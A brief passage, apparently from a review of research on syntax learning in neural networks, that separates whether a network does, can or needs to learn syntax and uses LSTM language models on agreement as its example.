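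They also separate three questions: whether a network does learn some aspect of syntax from given data and a given task, whether it can, and whether it needs to. One sound positive result is enough to show that it can, but repeated failures don't rule it out. Their example is agreement, on which early LSTM language models failed and later LSTMs succeeded. Whether a network needs to learn syntax is the hardest question to settle. Even if adding syntax improved a network's performance, that would only show that syntax can help, because the network might have improved by other means.
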